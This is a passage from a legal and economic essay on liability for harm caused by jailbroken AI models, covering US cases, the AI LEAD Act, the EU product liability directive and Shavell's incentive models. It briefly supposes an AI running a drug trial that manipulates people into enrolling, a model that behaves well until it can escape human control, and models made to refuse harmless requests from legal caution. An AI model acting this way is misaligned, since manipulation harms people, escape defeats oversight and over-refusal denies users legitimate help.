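The leading ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a chatbot that nobody had jailbroken. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used its Character.AI app, killed himself. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts the company's argument that software is not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida let the claim go ahead. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the court treated the app as a product so long as the alleged defect was in its design rather than in the ideas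 or expressions within it.

The homeowner could fit her claim into that distinction by basing it on weak safeguards. But if the model had only explained to the criminal how to attack the power station, the developer would argue that the harm came from the information, which the court's distinction excludes. This defence would be harder to make if the model had acted as an agent and carried out the attack itself.

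*Garcia* decided only that the claim could proceed, and it does not bind other courts. The judge refused permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review. In California, the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together several suits against OpenAI, but the title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In a similar dispute over social media, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features in March 2026, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to the platforms.

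Ramakrishnan identifies gaps that would remain in product liability even if courts agreed that a model is a product. These include open-source release, the storage of model weights and a developer's internal use of the model. People harmed by a stolen model might have a stronger claim under the explosives cases.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025), which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court.

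Its design-defect clause closely follows section 2(b). The claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. A developer at "better" would also win under this clause.

The bill's separate strict liability clause covers products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when people use or misuse them in a reasonably foreseeable way. The developer would be liable even if it "exercised all possible care". The clause could help the homeowner because jailbreaks are foreseeable misuse, but she would still have to prove a defective condition, a term the bill does not define.

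The alternative-design requirement refers only to the bill's claim for lack of reasonable care in design. The homeowner could argue that she does not need to show an alternative design for the strict liability claim, and that a court should apply consumer expectations instead, because the strict liability clause borrows the language of section 402A. The developer would answer that a design cannot be defective if nobody could reasonably have improved it. The sponsors could add a sentence saying whether the requirement also covers the strict liability claim, which would determine whether careful developers pay for jailbreaks.

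The developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification of the model. A company that publishes its model's weights might rely on this rule if a criminal retrained the model to remove its safeguards, but perhaps not if the criminal only used a prompt that bypassed them.

According to BillTrack50, the bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the day Durbin introduced it. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

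Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley has since announced another bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would do nothing for people harmed by a careful developer's AI. At a hearing, Hawley repeated that AI agents are "a product", and the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Most jailbreak victims are third parties, so they could benefit from this change.

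### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble mentions AI systems and covers software used through the cloud. The directive excludes mere information, so a European developer could argue, as an American one could, that a model's answers are information and not a product.

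The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU confirmed in a correction published in May. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a software update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. An injured person cannot ordinarily sue a private company on a directive alone, so a victim in a state that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law.

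A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, any relevant cybersecurity requirements and when it left the manufacturer's control. The claimant need not propose an alternative design. A better product does not by itself prove a defect, so the homeowner could not win merely by pointing to a rival with stronger safeguards.

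The foreseeable-use factor helps her less than she might hope. The European Union explains in the preamble that foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse by children or a tired machine operator. Elsewhere it describes foreseeable use as resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A criminal's attack on a power station is predictable but not lawful. That description would better fit a child who talks a chatbot out of its safeguards and gets hurt following its advice.

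The homeowner should rely on cybersecurity instead. A product can be defective because a vulnerability makes it less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The directive does not let the manufacturer of a defective product reduce its liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of someone exploiting such a vulnerability. A stranger's malice, which protected the landlord from liability in *Rickards*, would therefore not help this developer. But the claimant must first prove a defect, and not every successful attack proves one.

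Claimants get some help with proof. A court may order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

The directive compensates only natural persons, so the homeowner qualifies but the power company does not. It covers only injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. Of the 25 million dollars in residual harm broken down earlier, only 8 million was physical. The directive would exclude the power company's share of that 8 million, along with purely financial losses such as most fraud. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect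 some people who publish open-weight models.

### Known but incurable

If the homeowner proves a defect, the developer can still raise the European development risk defence. It must prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when it released the product or while the product remained within its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the developer itself knew. American lawyers use "state of the art" for the argument that no safer design was feasible at the time, whereas the European defence requires that the defect could not have been discovered.

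That hurts a developer relying on premise (1), because everyone in the industry knows that safeguards can fail. Anthropic's public statement that full robustness is probably impossible may be a good explanation of why the company could not fix the weakness, but the statement is also evidence that the weakness was known.

The developer would have to describe the defect more narrowly, arguing that it knew some jailbreaks existed but that nobody knew about this one until the criminal found it. *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case about infected blood, makes that argument difficult. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew of the risk but for years had no test to show which bags were infected. Mr Justice Burton held that the 1985 directive's very similar defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even though nobody could identify the infected bags.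 The new directive's preamble also weakens the developer's argument, since it states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

Even the narrow description may not protect the developer. If the criminal found the jailbreak using ordinary access to the model, the state of knowledge evidently allowed somebody to discover it. The developer could reply that success after millions of attempts does not show that the weakness was discoverable beforehand, but it has the burden of proof. Its position is also weaker if it hosts the model, because the relevant period continues while it controls the product. It can hardly argue that a jailbreak was undiscoverable if it left the jailbreak open after it became public.

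The European Union lets member states keep existing laws that remove the defence, provided they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. States may also adopt new laws removing it for specific categories of product, if those laws are proportionate and serve the public interest. A state could therefore abolish the defence for frontier models, though this would make little difference to the homeowner if the defence fails anyway.

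The developer has a better chance of winning by arguing that the model was not defective. In *A v National Blood Authority*, a case about blood infected with hepatitis C, Mr Justice Burton held that the infection being unavoidable was irrelevant to how much safety the public could expect. Later English judges disagreed and were willing to consider whether a risk was avoidable. The infected bags of blood also differed from the ordinary ones, whereas every copy of a model shares its weakness to jailbreaks. A court could reasonably decide that people are entitled to expect good safeguards but not perfect ones, in which case a developer with good safeguards would probably win.

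A court could also decide that people are entitled to expect a model sold to the general public not to attack power stations, however hard that is to prevent. The preamble gives this reading some support, because under it a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe, and people may expect more safety from especially dangerous products. The homeowner could then recover from a developer that had done everything reasonable, which she could not do under section 2(b). The directive's text allows either result, and European courts have not yet chosen between them for AI.

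## Making the developer pay: incentives and their limits

Making a careful developer pay for the $25 million of harm that remains at "better" moves the loss from one group of people to another without undoing the harm, and lawyers on both sides charge for the work. Premise (4), that the business should bear the loss, therefore needs a reason. The economic reason is that developers who have to pay will behave differently, so fewer people get hurt.

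### A traction engine and an exploding bottle

Judges were making the economic claim in the nineteenth century. In the English case *Powell v Fall*, sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road set fire to a haystack. The case proceeded on the basis that the engine's crew had taken all reasonable care. In 1880 Lord Justice Bramwell found no statute that exempted the owner and upheld the ruling that he must pay. In his reasoning, quoted by Ramakrishnan, a dangerous machine that does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". If it does earn enough, the owner can afford to compensate people.

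Under Bramwell's rule, liability tests whether an activity is worth having. The test works only if earnings from the activity reflect its value to everyone. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for AI is that a developer's earnings do not reflect the value of its AI to everyone.

The American version of the argument began with *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola into a restaurant refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand badly. Another employee threw away the pieces, and Escola could not identify anything the bottling company had done wrong. The Supreme Court of California still upheld the jury's verdict for her. An engineer had testified that the industry's tests for hidden flaws in new bottles were "pretty near" infallible. Chief Justice Gibson reasoned that sound bottles do not ordinarily explode, so the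 jury could infer that the company had been careless.

That inference would do little to help the victim of a jailbreak. It works only for accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone is negligent, and according to premise (1), jailbreaks happen to careful developers too.

Justice Traynor agreed that Escola should win but thought the company should have to pay even if it had been careful. He wrote that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring, while the public cannot. An injury may also be "an overwhelming misfortune" to one person, but the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. He added that courts were already close to strict liability when they let juries infer negligence despite strong evidence of care, and that they should admit it. Chamallas and Finley (2020) note in *Commentary on Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling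 Co. of Fresno* that people often trace strict product liability to this opinion.

Making the developer pay has the benefit of spreading the loss. If 25 people a year each lose a million dollars to fraud and the model has a million subscribers, charging each subscriber an extra $25 a year would cover everything. But a public fund or the victims' own insurers could spread the loss too, so this is not a reason to choose the developer in particular. Keating gives such a reason in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*. He argues that the people who profit from an activity should share the cost of its injuries, and that unrelated activities should not bear it. This is largely a view about fairness, though Keating notes that writers often link it to economic efficiency.

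Enterprise liability first took hold outside tort law, in the workers' compensation statutes that England and American states passed around 1900. By the 1980s it had changed American tort law so much that the law professor George Priest compared its effect to that of Brown v. Board of Education, the school desegregation ruling, as Rabin recalls in *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability*.

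Guido Calabresi, who later wrote the lenient ruling on causation in *Zuchowicz*, made the deterrence argument more precise when he was a law professor by looking for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts stop working out whether a precaution had been worth taking, as the Hand formula requires. A court would decide only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. That party would bear the loss and decide for itself which precautions to take.

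A criminal who jailbreaks a model could most easily avoid the harm, by not committing the crime, but usually can't be found or can't pay damages. That leaves the victim, the business that deploys the model and the developer. Trout (2024) reports in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that researchers tend to pick the developer, and that the deploying business matters less as models become more autonomous. There will be exceptions, such as a hospital that might have stopped a jailbroken agent by spending an afternoon installing a security update it had ignored for a year.

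In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) treat the loss that remains when everyone has been careful as something the law can allocate separately, and even divide among the parties.

### How carefully, and how much

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares what a self-interested business would do under the two rules. If courts set the standard of care correctly, both rules lead it to take proper care. Only strict liability also leads it to carry on the right amount of the activity.

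The safeguards table can illustrate this. Suppose the developer would make $30 million a year in profit before safety costs, bears the whole cost of the safeguards, and is the only one who benefits from the model. Suppose also that courts treat the "better" safeguards as reasonable care and make a careless developer pay for all the harm.

| Safeguards (invented figures, millions of dollars a year) | Cost | Expected harm | Developer's net profit under negligence | Developer's net profit under strict liability |
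|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | −70 | −70 |
| Basic | 5 | 40 | −15 | −15 |
| Better | 15 | 25 | +15 | −10 |
| Strongest | 45 | 20 | −15 | −35 |

"Better" is the developer's best choice of safeguards under both rules. Under negligence, it then pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it releases the model and makes 15 million. Under strict liability, it would lose money at every level of safeguards, so it keeps the model off the market. Because nobody else benefits, the last column also shows the gain or loss to society. Society is 10 million better off if the developer does not release the model.

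If Ramakrishnan is right that a court can call the release itself careless, the developer would lose 10 million under negligence too. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, thinks courts rarely make such findings because they lack the information to judge how much of an activity is desirable. Under strict liability they do not need that information, because the developer knows what it expects to earn and the court has to know only how much harm the model caused.

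This argument gives premise (4) only limited support. Premise (3) holds only for developers whose models are worth releasing. If the profit in the example were 100 million, the developer would keep 85 million under negligence and 60 million under strict liability, and it would release the model either way. For release decisions, Shavell's result applies mainly to developers who are arguably already at fault but whom a court might not find negligent. That is a good reason to distrust negligence law, but it does not explain why a developer should pay for harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

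A developer with a worthwhile model still has to decide how much of it to supply. In Shavell's driving example, a careful trip costs the driver $50 and imposes $70 of expected harm on others. A driver liable only for negligence will take a trip worth $60 to him, although its full cost is $120. Similarly, a developer might open its hacking-capable agent to anonymous users, adding $3 million in profit and $5 million in expected harm. It would open the agent under negligence, unless a court would call anonymous access careless, but not under strict liability.

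Shavell also uses taxis to show how liability affects prices. Under negligence, fares cover the cost of careful driving but not the remaining injuries to pedestrians, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover those injuries and people take fewer. If the passengers were the ones at risk and knew it, they would consider the danger when deciding whether to ride, and negligence would work well enough. Jailbreaks mostly harm strangers, so the developer's customers have no such reason to use its product less.

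But the taxi example fits jailbreaks imperfectly, because every taxi ride adds a little danger, while nearly all of a model's subscribers add none. Charging everyone another $25 would drive away some honest users but hardly deter a criminal hoping to steal a million dollars. A developer would reduce the harm more by vetting or restricting the riskiest kinds of access, and strict liability would give it a reason to identify them.

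### Precautions that nobody could prove

The table assumes that courts know which safeguards are worth having, but they often do not. Shavell gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. If the firm pays for every accident, it may buy a safer crane. Under negligence it may keep the old one, because a victim would struggle to prove that the firm had clearly needed a replacement. Likewise, a blasting firm might know of a new test for predicting dangers when no court has heard of the test.

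Suppose only the developer's engineers know that reviewing suspicious accounts within an hour, instead of a day, would cost $1 million a year and prevent $4 million of harm. Under negligence, a developer at the "better" level could keep the $1 million, because no claimant could prove that it should have reviewed accounts faster, but under strict liability it would spend the money to avoid paying for the $4 million of harm. So the developer could reasonably prevent some of the $25 million of harm that a court would regard as unpreventable. This is a better reason for shifting the loss to the developer than the argument about release, because it applies to models that are well worth having.

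Shavell notes that under a negligence rule, a business unsure how much care a court will require may take too much to be safe. An AI developer, for example, could make its model refuse harmless requests. Under strict liability, the developer doesn't have to guess what a court will call reasonable.

A precaution may also be impossible today only because nobody has invented it. Suppose research could produce a safeguard that costs $3 million a year to run and cuts the remaining harm from $25 million a year to $10 million. A strictly liable developer with a profitable model would save $12 million a year and could recover $20 million of research costs in less than two years. Under negligence, the developer would not be paying for the $25 million in harm, so the invention would save it nothing. Courts might then require the new safeguard, leaving the developer $3 million a year worse off.

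The invention would also lead a strictly liable developer to release the model in the table instead of holding it back, because safeguards and harm would now total 28 million, less than the 30 million profit. Weil's advice to hold a dangerous model back until safeguards improve is easier to follow if the developer has a financial reason to improve them.

Developers already have other reasons to do this research. Anthropic trained its new classifier in June 2026 while a government order was keeping its models offline, not because it had lost a lawsuit. Strict liability would still produce too little research because, as Weil acknowledges, safety research is a public good, and a company captures only part of the benefit. If four competitors could copy the new safeguard and each of the five companies saved 12 million a year, it would be worth 60 million a year to the industry but only 12 million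 to its inventor. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies to make up the difference.

### What the victims could have done

Strict liability can also weaken victims' reasons to protect themselves. Under negligence, people bear any loss a careful business causes, so they have a financial reason to take every worthwhile precaution. Under strict liability, they need only avoid carelessness that a court would hold against them. Shavell proved in 1980 that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can get both sides' behaviour exactly right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of activity.

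Shavell argues that injurers' behaviour usually matters more than victims'. A blasting firm has many complicated precautions to consider, while its neighbours have a few simple ones that courts can check. People also try hard to avoid injury whatever the law says about compensation. He concedes that this second point does not apply if only property is at risk.

That concession matters for jailbreaks because $17 million of the $25 million in residual harm broken down earlier was financial loss. A company that expected full compensation might spend less on backups or on checking unusual payment requests. Courts could reduce the company's damages for obvious lapses, such as leaving a known flaw unfixed, but would miss subtler ones. The economic case for strict liability is therefore stronger when a jailbreak injures people than when it costs a well-equipped company money.

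### When the developer cannot pay

The calculations so far assume that the developer can pay for whatever harm it causes. A business is judgment-proof if it could owe more than it has. If a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the business, one five times worse would cost it nothing extra.

Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2% with no safety regime. The developer can choose between three regimes. The other amounts below follow from his figures.

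| Safety regime (millions of dollars) | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm | Developer's expected loss of assets | Developer's total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 400 | 5 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Moving from basic to advanced prevents $1 billion of expected harm, but it costs the developer another $40 million and protects only $25 million of its own money.

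Negligence can do better here because a careful developer owes nothing. If courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can avoid liability by spending 50 million on it, which is less than the 60 million it would expect to lose with the basic regime. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can then tell its executives that good safety practice will protect the company from ruin, which they could not say under strict liability.

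He claims that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime too, but his figures do not support this. That regime costs 200 million, and the developer can limit its expected loss to 60 million by choosing the basic one. If courts demanded comprehensive safety, as the Hand formula implies they should, the developer would still choose the basic regime and risk liability. On these figures, negligence works better than strict liability only if the court sets the standard too low.

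The advantage also depends on how much the developer owns. With the legal standard set at "advanced", negligence leads the developer to adopt that regime once it owns $4 billion, while strict liability does so only at $8 billion. For the comprehensive regime, the thresholds are $30 billion under negligence and $37.5 billion under strict liability. The largest technology companies own more than that, so the possibility of a catastrophe this large is a stronger objection to strict liability for a start-up than for Google.

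Smaller disasters can have the same effect. Suppose all the harm in the safeguards example came from a possible billion-dollar disaster, and the developer had assets of $300 million. Under strict liability, its expected costs, including damages, would be $17 million with the basic safeguards and $22.5 million with the better ones. It would choose the basic safeguards and, with a profit of $30 million before safety costs, release a model that makes society $15 million worse off. Under negligence, it would choose the better safeguards, because they would cost it $15 million rather than the expected $17 million for the basic ones, but it would still release the model. If the harm consisted of 25 separate million-dollar frauds a year, the same developer could pay for them all, and strict liability would work as intended.

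A developer that can pay may also misjudge the risk. Trout suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that underestimate it most. If the developer in the safeguards example believed every harm figure was two-fifths of its true size, strict liability would lead it to stop at "basic" and release the model, whereas a clear negligence standard would still move it to "better". Trout also doubts that liability far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it mainly to reduce how much they do. This is one reason he proposes a cap on liability, together with compulsory insurance.

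### Charging for near misses

Weil recognises that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. He proposes making developers pay for that risk when their systems cause smaller harms. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it has trouble recruiting honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Weil would have the court compensate them and add punitive damages to reflect the much larger catastrophe that the same kind of behaviour could have caused.

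Using punitive damages for near misses to deter catastrophes depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. For Ramakrishnan's $200 billion catastrophe, if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, a court could charge $200 million for each one, which a company with $5 billion could pay. If there were only 10, the court would have to charge $20 billion, more than the company has. The charge exceeds $5 billion whenever there are fewer than 40 near misses per catastrophe. Weil uses the same figures of 1,000 and 10, and accepts that punitive damages are unlikely to deter the worst disasters if near misses are rare.

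With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the incentive could be very strong. If Ramakrishnan's percentages are annual risks, the basic regime would produce ten near misses a year and $2 billion in punitive damages. The comprehensive regime would produce one near miss and reduce the developer's total cost to $400 million. The developer would then choose the regime that is best for society, provided that near misses fell in proportion to the catastrophic risk. If it found a way to prevent the small incidents without reducing that risk, it would avoid the punitive damages but make no one much safer.

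Jailbreaks may give more warnings than the threat that worries Weil most, a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. Criminals have no reason to wait for one big opportunity, and a jailbroken agent that breaks into a power company's network without cutting off the electricity would be an obvious near miss. But warnings about one danger may reveal little about another. For example, a court could not estimate from a thousand frauds how likely the model was to help somebody make a biological weapon.

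Courts do not currently award punitive damages against careful defendants, so the law would have to change to allow them. A court would also have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that had not happened. That may be harder than deciding whether a safeguard was reasonable, and advocates of strict liability hope to spare judges and juries such difficult questions about AI safety.

### Testing, records and published weights

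A company that tests a dangerous product may create evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan points out that test results can help victims show that the product caused their injuries, and can expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the danger. A negligence rule partly offsets this risk, because thorough testing is also evidence of reasonable care. Under strict liability, evidence of care is much less useful to the company, and evidence of causation is more damaging because the victim no longer has to prove carelessness as well.

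Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability would probably make developers less willing to look for risks. Shavell's argument about hidden precautions implies the opposite, because a developer that pays for every successful jailbreak saves money by finding the weakness first. A strictly liable developer might respond in both ways, searching harder for weaknesses it can fix cheaply while keeping fewer records and publishing less about those it cannot fix. That would be a serious loss to regulators and outside researchers, who rely heavily on developers for information about new risks.

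The need to prove causation could also affect how a developer releases its model. Publishing a model is more dangerous than hosting it because criminals can strip out the safeguards, but publishing may lead to fewer successful claims because victims find it harder to trace a crime to a published model.

Suppose publishing the model's weights in the safeguards example would raise the expected harm from 25 to 60 million dollars a year, but only a fifth of the losses could be traced to the model. The developer would then pay 12 million in damages. Suppose also that it would spend 15 million on safeguards and make 30 million before safety costs whether it hosted the model or published the weights. Under strict liability, it would lose 10 million by hosting the model but make 3 million by publishing the weights, even though publication would leave society with a net loss of 45 million.

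Under negligence, the developer would make 15 million by hosting the model with the better safeguards. If courts treated publishing the weights as careless, publishing would leave it with only 3 million, so it would host. If courts refused to consider whether the developer hosted or published the model, negligence would give it no financial reason to prefer either. Hosting often earns more than giving the weights away, which weakens the incentive to publish under either liability rule. Courts could weaken it further by requiring less proof of causation, as they have in cases about missing warnings, but if several developers had published similar models, courts would risk holding the wrong one liable.

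## Whether liability without control is unfair

Premise (4) would make a developer pay for harm from jailbreaks that it took every reasonable step to prevent. In the case of the homeowner whose house burned down after the attack on the power station, the developer had been careful, and its engineers had no way of knowing that this jailbreak would work. The developer can object that making it pay would be unfair, however much the rule improved other companies' incentives, because it is unfair to hold someone responsible for what they could not have avoided, and the developer could not have avoided this jailbreak.

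Lord Moulton reasoned similarly when he excused the landlord whose basin a stranger had blocked. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) compares liability rules across legal systems and concludes that even strict liability presupposes a defendant who created a source of danger and had the "ability to control" it. If this is right, strict liability was not meant for developers who lack control.

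The philosopher H.L.A. Hart had a related worry, which Gardner (2014) examines in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*. Hart thought that people should be able to find out the legal consequences of their actions and then choose whether to risk them. Strict liability takes away some of that choice, since a person can try hard to follow the rule and still break it. But Hart was writing about criminal punishment, and the homeowner is only seeking compensation for the value of her house.

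### Paying without being blamed

"Responsible" can mean that someone deserves blame or only that they ought to pay for the damage. Blaming a careful developer for a crime it tried to prevent would be unfair, but it might still owe money. Lawyers usually approach that question through *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 case about a ship that damaged a dock during a storm.

On 27 November 1905, the steamship Reynolds finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in a 50-mile-an-hour wind. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come, so they kept the ship tied up and replaced ropes that wore through or broke, sometimes with thicker ones. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the captain had been right to stay, because leaving would have been highly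 imprudent, but it still made the shipowner pay. Justice O'Brien compared the case to that of a starving man, who does no moral wrong by taking the food he needs but should pay for it once he can.

Gardner thinks ordinary morality works this way too. People who do harm blamelessly may still have to repair it, or at least apologise or explain. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, likewise defends a kind of responsibility that need not be a reason for blame or punishment. He is more interested in how people should act in light of what they have brought about than in how others should judge them.

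*Vincent* is unhelpful to the homeowner in other respects. The captain deliberately saved his ship by letting it damage the dock. O'Brien wrote that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the ropes had broken without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, and he set aside cases in which the injury was "beyond the control of the defendant". A developer would say that a jailbreak is like the ropes breaking, or like a stranger cutting them. The homeowner would reply that the developer kept its model online knowing roughly how much harm that would do to other people.

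Her reply works better for frequent, predictable harms than for rare disasters. If the $25 million of residual harm consists of 25 frauds a year, the developer knows the damage will happen and continues for the sake of something more valuable, much as the captain did. If it consists of a one-in-forty chance of a billion-dollar disaster, the disaster looks more like an accident. Even with the frauds, the developer uses nothing that belongs to the victims, whereas the captain was using the dock. *Vincent* is therefore good evidence that a blameless person can owe compensation, but much weaker evidence that this developer does.

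Liability might still carry a stigma. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, answers that courts condemn the defendant's conduct when they find negligence, but only the failure to pay for the harm when they impose strict liability. Newspaper readers may miss that distinction, but a developer that cares about its reputation should prefer strict liability to being found negligent by a court that stretches the concept to help a sympathetic victim.

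Punitive damages are harder to defend than compensation. Even careful developers would pay Weil's charges for near misses, which go far beyond repairing the harm to the person who sued. The reply that compensation isn't punishment doesn't justify these charges against the objection that developers can't fully prevent jailbreaks. Weil would need a further argument, perhaps that the extra money is a fee for imposing a risk, but then it would be strange to pay the fee to whoever happened to sue.

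### Five things a developer might control

Once the model was online, the developer could not have prevented this particular attack, but it did make earlier decisions. Gardner criticises another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, for saying that strict liability demands the impossible. Someone whose dynamite causes a fatal blast could have bought less dynamite, and a landlord whose tenant turns a house into a drug den could have picked a different tenant. In Gardner's view, it was possible for them to avoid liability, but they had no way to make sure of it.

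A developer might control the particular attack, attacks of that general kind, the model's capabilities, who has access to it, or whether anyone outside the company can use it at all. Developers differ in which of these they control.

| The company's position | This attack | Attacks of this kind | The model's capabilities | Who has access | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts a model it has released | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
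| Lost an unreleased model to thieves | No | Partly, through its security | Yes | Not after the theft | Never released it |
| Hosts a model that a later discovery makes breakable | Not the first one | Partly, once it knows | Yes | Yes | Yes, and can withdraw it |
| Published the weights of such a model | No | No | Only before publication | Only before publication | Only before publication |

If fairness required control over the particular attack, hardly any liability would be fair, including liability for negligence. Keating retells a story by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron about two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune drives on without incident, but Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will never walk again and sues him for $5 million. They were equally careless, and neither controlled whether the traffic ahead would slow down. Zipursky points out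 in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that tort law makes a negligent driver pay only if he injures someone. Defending Fate's liability on the ground that he controlled where he looked concedes that control over some earlier choice can be enough.

An earlier choice by the defendant can't be enough to make liability fair. A person who lends a neighbour a ladder chose to lend it, but nobody thinks she should pay if the neighbour uses it for a burglary. Erdélyi and Erdélyi more plausibly require the defendant to have created a source of danger and to have been able to recognise both that it was dangerous and what sort of harm it might do, because people cannot control a danger they have no means of recognising.

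Jailbreaks usually meet that requirement. Erdélyi and Erdélyi focus mainly on failures that nobody could have anticipated, and give three examples from image recognition. A system trained on ten pictures of wolves and ten of huskies learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf. Glasses with a colourful frame fooled a face-recognition system. Changes too slight for people to see led another system to label a school bus an ostrich. The glasses and the altered pictures were deliberate attacks, similar to jailbreaks. Developers now expect such attacks, even though they seldom know which input will work.

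The fairness of strict liability seems to depend on whether the company knew or could have known that its model had a dangerous ability, and whether it had a real choice about building, keeping or releasing it. A company that releases a hosted model with strong hacking skills meets both conditions. It could have limited the model to vetted customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

Theft is a less straightforward case, because a company whose model is stolen before release never chose to give it to anyone. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argues that compulsion excuses a defendant even under strict liability, and he cites an English judgment of 1616 that imagined someone seizing a man's hand and hitting a third person with it. Thieves who misuse a stolen model also use something of the company's to harm others without its consent. But unlike the man in the example,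 the company helped create the danger, by building the model and keeping it where thieves could get at it. Its excuse would be much stronger if it had been training a weather model and had no reason to suspect that the model could also find flaws in software.

A model's safeguards might withstand every known attack for two years, until somebody discovers a method that defeats them all. The developer might then invoke Fletcher's other excuse, unavoidable ignorance. In a Utah case, a company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The court ruled for the company because nobody would have anticipated this. Formally, the ruling was about how far liability for blasting extends, but Fletcher thinks the real reason was that the company's ignorance was excusable. The developer's ignorance is less complete because, although it did not know the method,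 it knew that people would keep looking for one, just as a blaster knows that rocks may fly without knowing where they will land.

A developer that hosts its model can still switch it off after someone discovers a jailbreak. A developer that published the weights gave up that control voluntarily, and it would be odd if doing so made it less responsible.

Hart's concern about warning still applies if a court announces strict liability for the first time in the homeowner's case, because the developer would have set its prices and bought its insurance on the assumption that it would be liable only if it was careless. That would be somewhat unfair, although judges change the common law in this way fairly often, as New York's judges did for blasting. A legislature could avoid the problem by covering only models released after the statute took effect.

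### Risks that run in one direction

Even if making the developer pay would not be unfair, the homeowner still needs a reason why the developer should. Fletcher's reason is that people are entitled to roughly equal security from one another. They must accept the risks that everyone imposes on everyone else, such as those of ordinary driving. But someone harmed by a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from any she imposes in return has a right to compensation, however useful the risky activity is. Two pilots flying close together impose the same risk of collision on each other, so one who sues the other must prove negligence. A person on the ground poses no danger to aircraft, so she can sue a pilot whose plane injures her without having to prove negligence.

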